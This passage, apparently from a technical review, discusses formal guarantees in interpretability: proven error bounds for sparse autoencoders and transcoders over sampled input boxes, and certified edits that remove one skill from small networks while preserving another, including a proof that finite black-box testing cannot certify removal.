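Training also did little to help prove which features stay in the top 20. A feature provably stays there if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Only 2 or 3 features met this condition. The test is pessimistic because it compares one feature's lowest value with the highest values of others, which may not occur on the same input. The trained autoencoder also has only 13.9 active features on average, so its top 20 must often include inactive ones.

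A faithful replacement network should change its features when the model's computation changes, so an unstable list doesn't always mean that the replacement is wrong. The model itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the instability to the model.

### Boxes built from samples

These proofs hold for every vector in a layer's box, but they don't establish that the box covers every relevant sentence. Ladner and Althoff built each box from the paraphrases they ran, so a paraphrase outside that sample may produce a vector outside the box, where the error has no proven limit. Propagating a set of possible texts through the earlier layers would have been sound, but the sets become too large to be useful.

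The proofs for different layers also don't combine into a proof for the whole model. If a transcoder replaces one MLP, its error changes the input to the next layer, and that input may fall outside the next layer's box. The changed input can also make the next transcoder's error larger. Each proof compares a layer with its replacement on the same input, so it doesn't bound how much the final logits would change if several layers were replaced.

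Ladner and Althoff propose checking the model block by block, proving that every output of one block lies within the box for the next. The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five for the layer-6 autoencoder of GPT-2. Larger boxes would cover more inputs but loosen the error bounds. Ladner and Althoff suggest spending more computation on the bounds or retraining parts of the language model to be more robust.

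### Certified edits

A circuit also predicts what happens when someone changes the network. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves such predictions for small networks with two skills. Each skill has its own output, which is positive when the skill is active. An edit removes skill A if A's output becomes zero or negative for every input in a region where it used to be positive. The edit preserves skill B if B's output still has the right sign both where B should be active and where it shouldn't.

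The certified radius measures how far the region can expand in every direction before the claim fails. An exact solver can find it for ReLU networks. Bound propagation gives a lower limit on the radius and also works for softmax and LayerNorm, which the exact solver can't represent.

On a network with two inputs, both methods give a radius of 0.5 for removal and 0.0996 for preservation. The 0.5 is probably the end of the search range, since Uddin and colleagues elsewhere report at least 0.6 for removal in such a network. The preservation radius is therefore the better test of whether the methods agree, but the network is too small to show how tight the bounds are on larger ones.

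The exact method works on one kind of tiny transformer, which is eight dimensions wide and uses only piecewise-linear operations. Removing skill A requires switching off an attention head and three MLP neurons together, because switching off only the head or only the neurons leaves the skill working. The solver proved that this edit removes the skill for every token sequence the model accepts, even with noise of up to 0.0156 added to each embedding coordinate. The noise radius for preserving skill B fell from 0.0344 before the edit to 0.0125 after it. With slightly longer sequences or wider vectors, the proof became too loose or the solver ran out of time.

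For a two-layer transformer with softmax and LayerNorm, Uddin and colleagues used CROWN. They also ran attacks, which give an upper limit on the true radius:

| Claim after the edit | Proven radius | Smallest radius where an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A is gone | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The true radius lies between the two numbers in each row, the larger of which is 3 to 10 times the smaller. The proven radii are tiny compared with a change of wording. The smallest swap of one token for another moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the proven radius for removal. The edit blocks attention at certain positions because the researchers found no separate group of heads and neurons that performed skill A.

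### Edits that pass every test

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no fixed procedure that only runs the edited network on finitely many inputs can certify removal. Their argument adds three ReLUs to skill A's output:

$$\beta\bigl[\mathrm{relu}(x-c+w)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-c)+\mathrm{relu}(x-c-w)\bigr].$$

This expression is zero except between $c-w$ and $c+w$, where it rises to a peak of $\beta w$. If that interval lies between the test points, the tests can't detect the peak, and a large enough $\beta$ makes the skill active again near $c$. The result also covers procedures that choose each input based on earlier answers, but not random tests or methods that inspect the weights.

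In one constructed network, the edit passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points, but the exact solver found an input where the skill survived. Among 160 ordinarily trained networks with four or five inputs, three also had edits that passed a full grid and 1,000 random inputs but failed the exact check. In those three, the region where the skill survived probably covers less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. A region that small hardly affects average behaviour, but someone who searches for a failure may find it.

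The proofs need a precise rule for when a skill is present. The skills studied here, such as adding two numbers modulo 5 or recognising whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, have one. Uddin and colleagues point out that harmful abilities of real language models often have no such rule, so it may be impossible to state exactly, and therefore to prove, that one has been removed.
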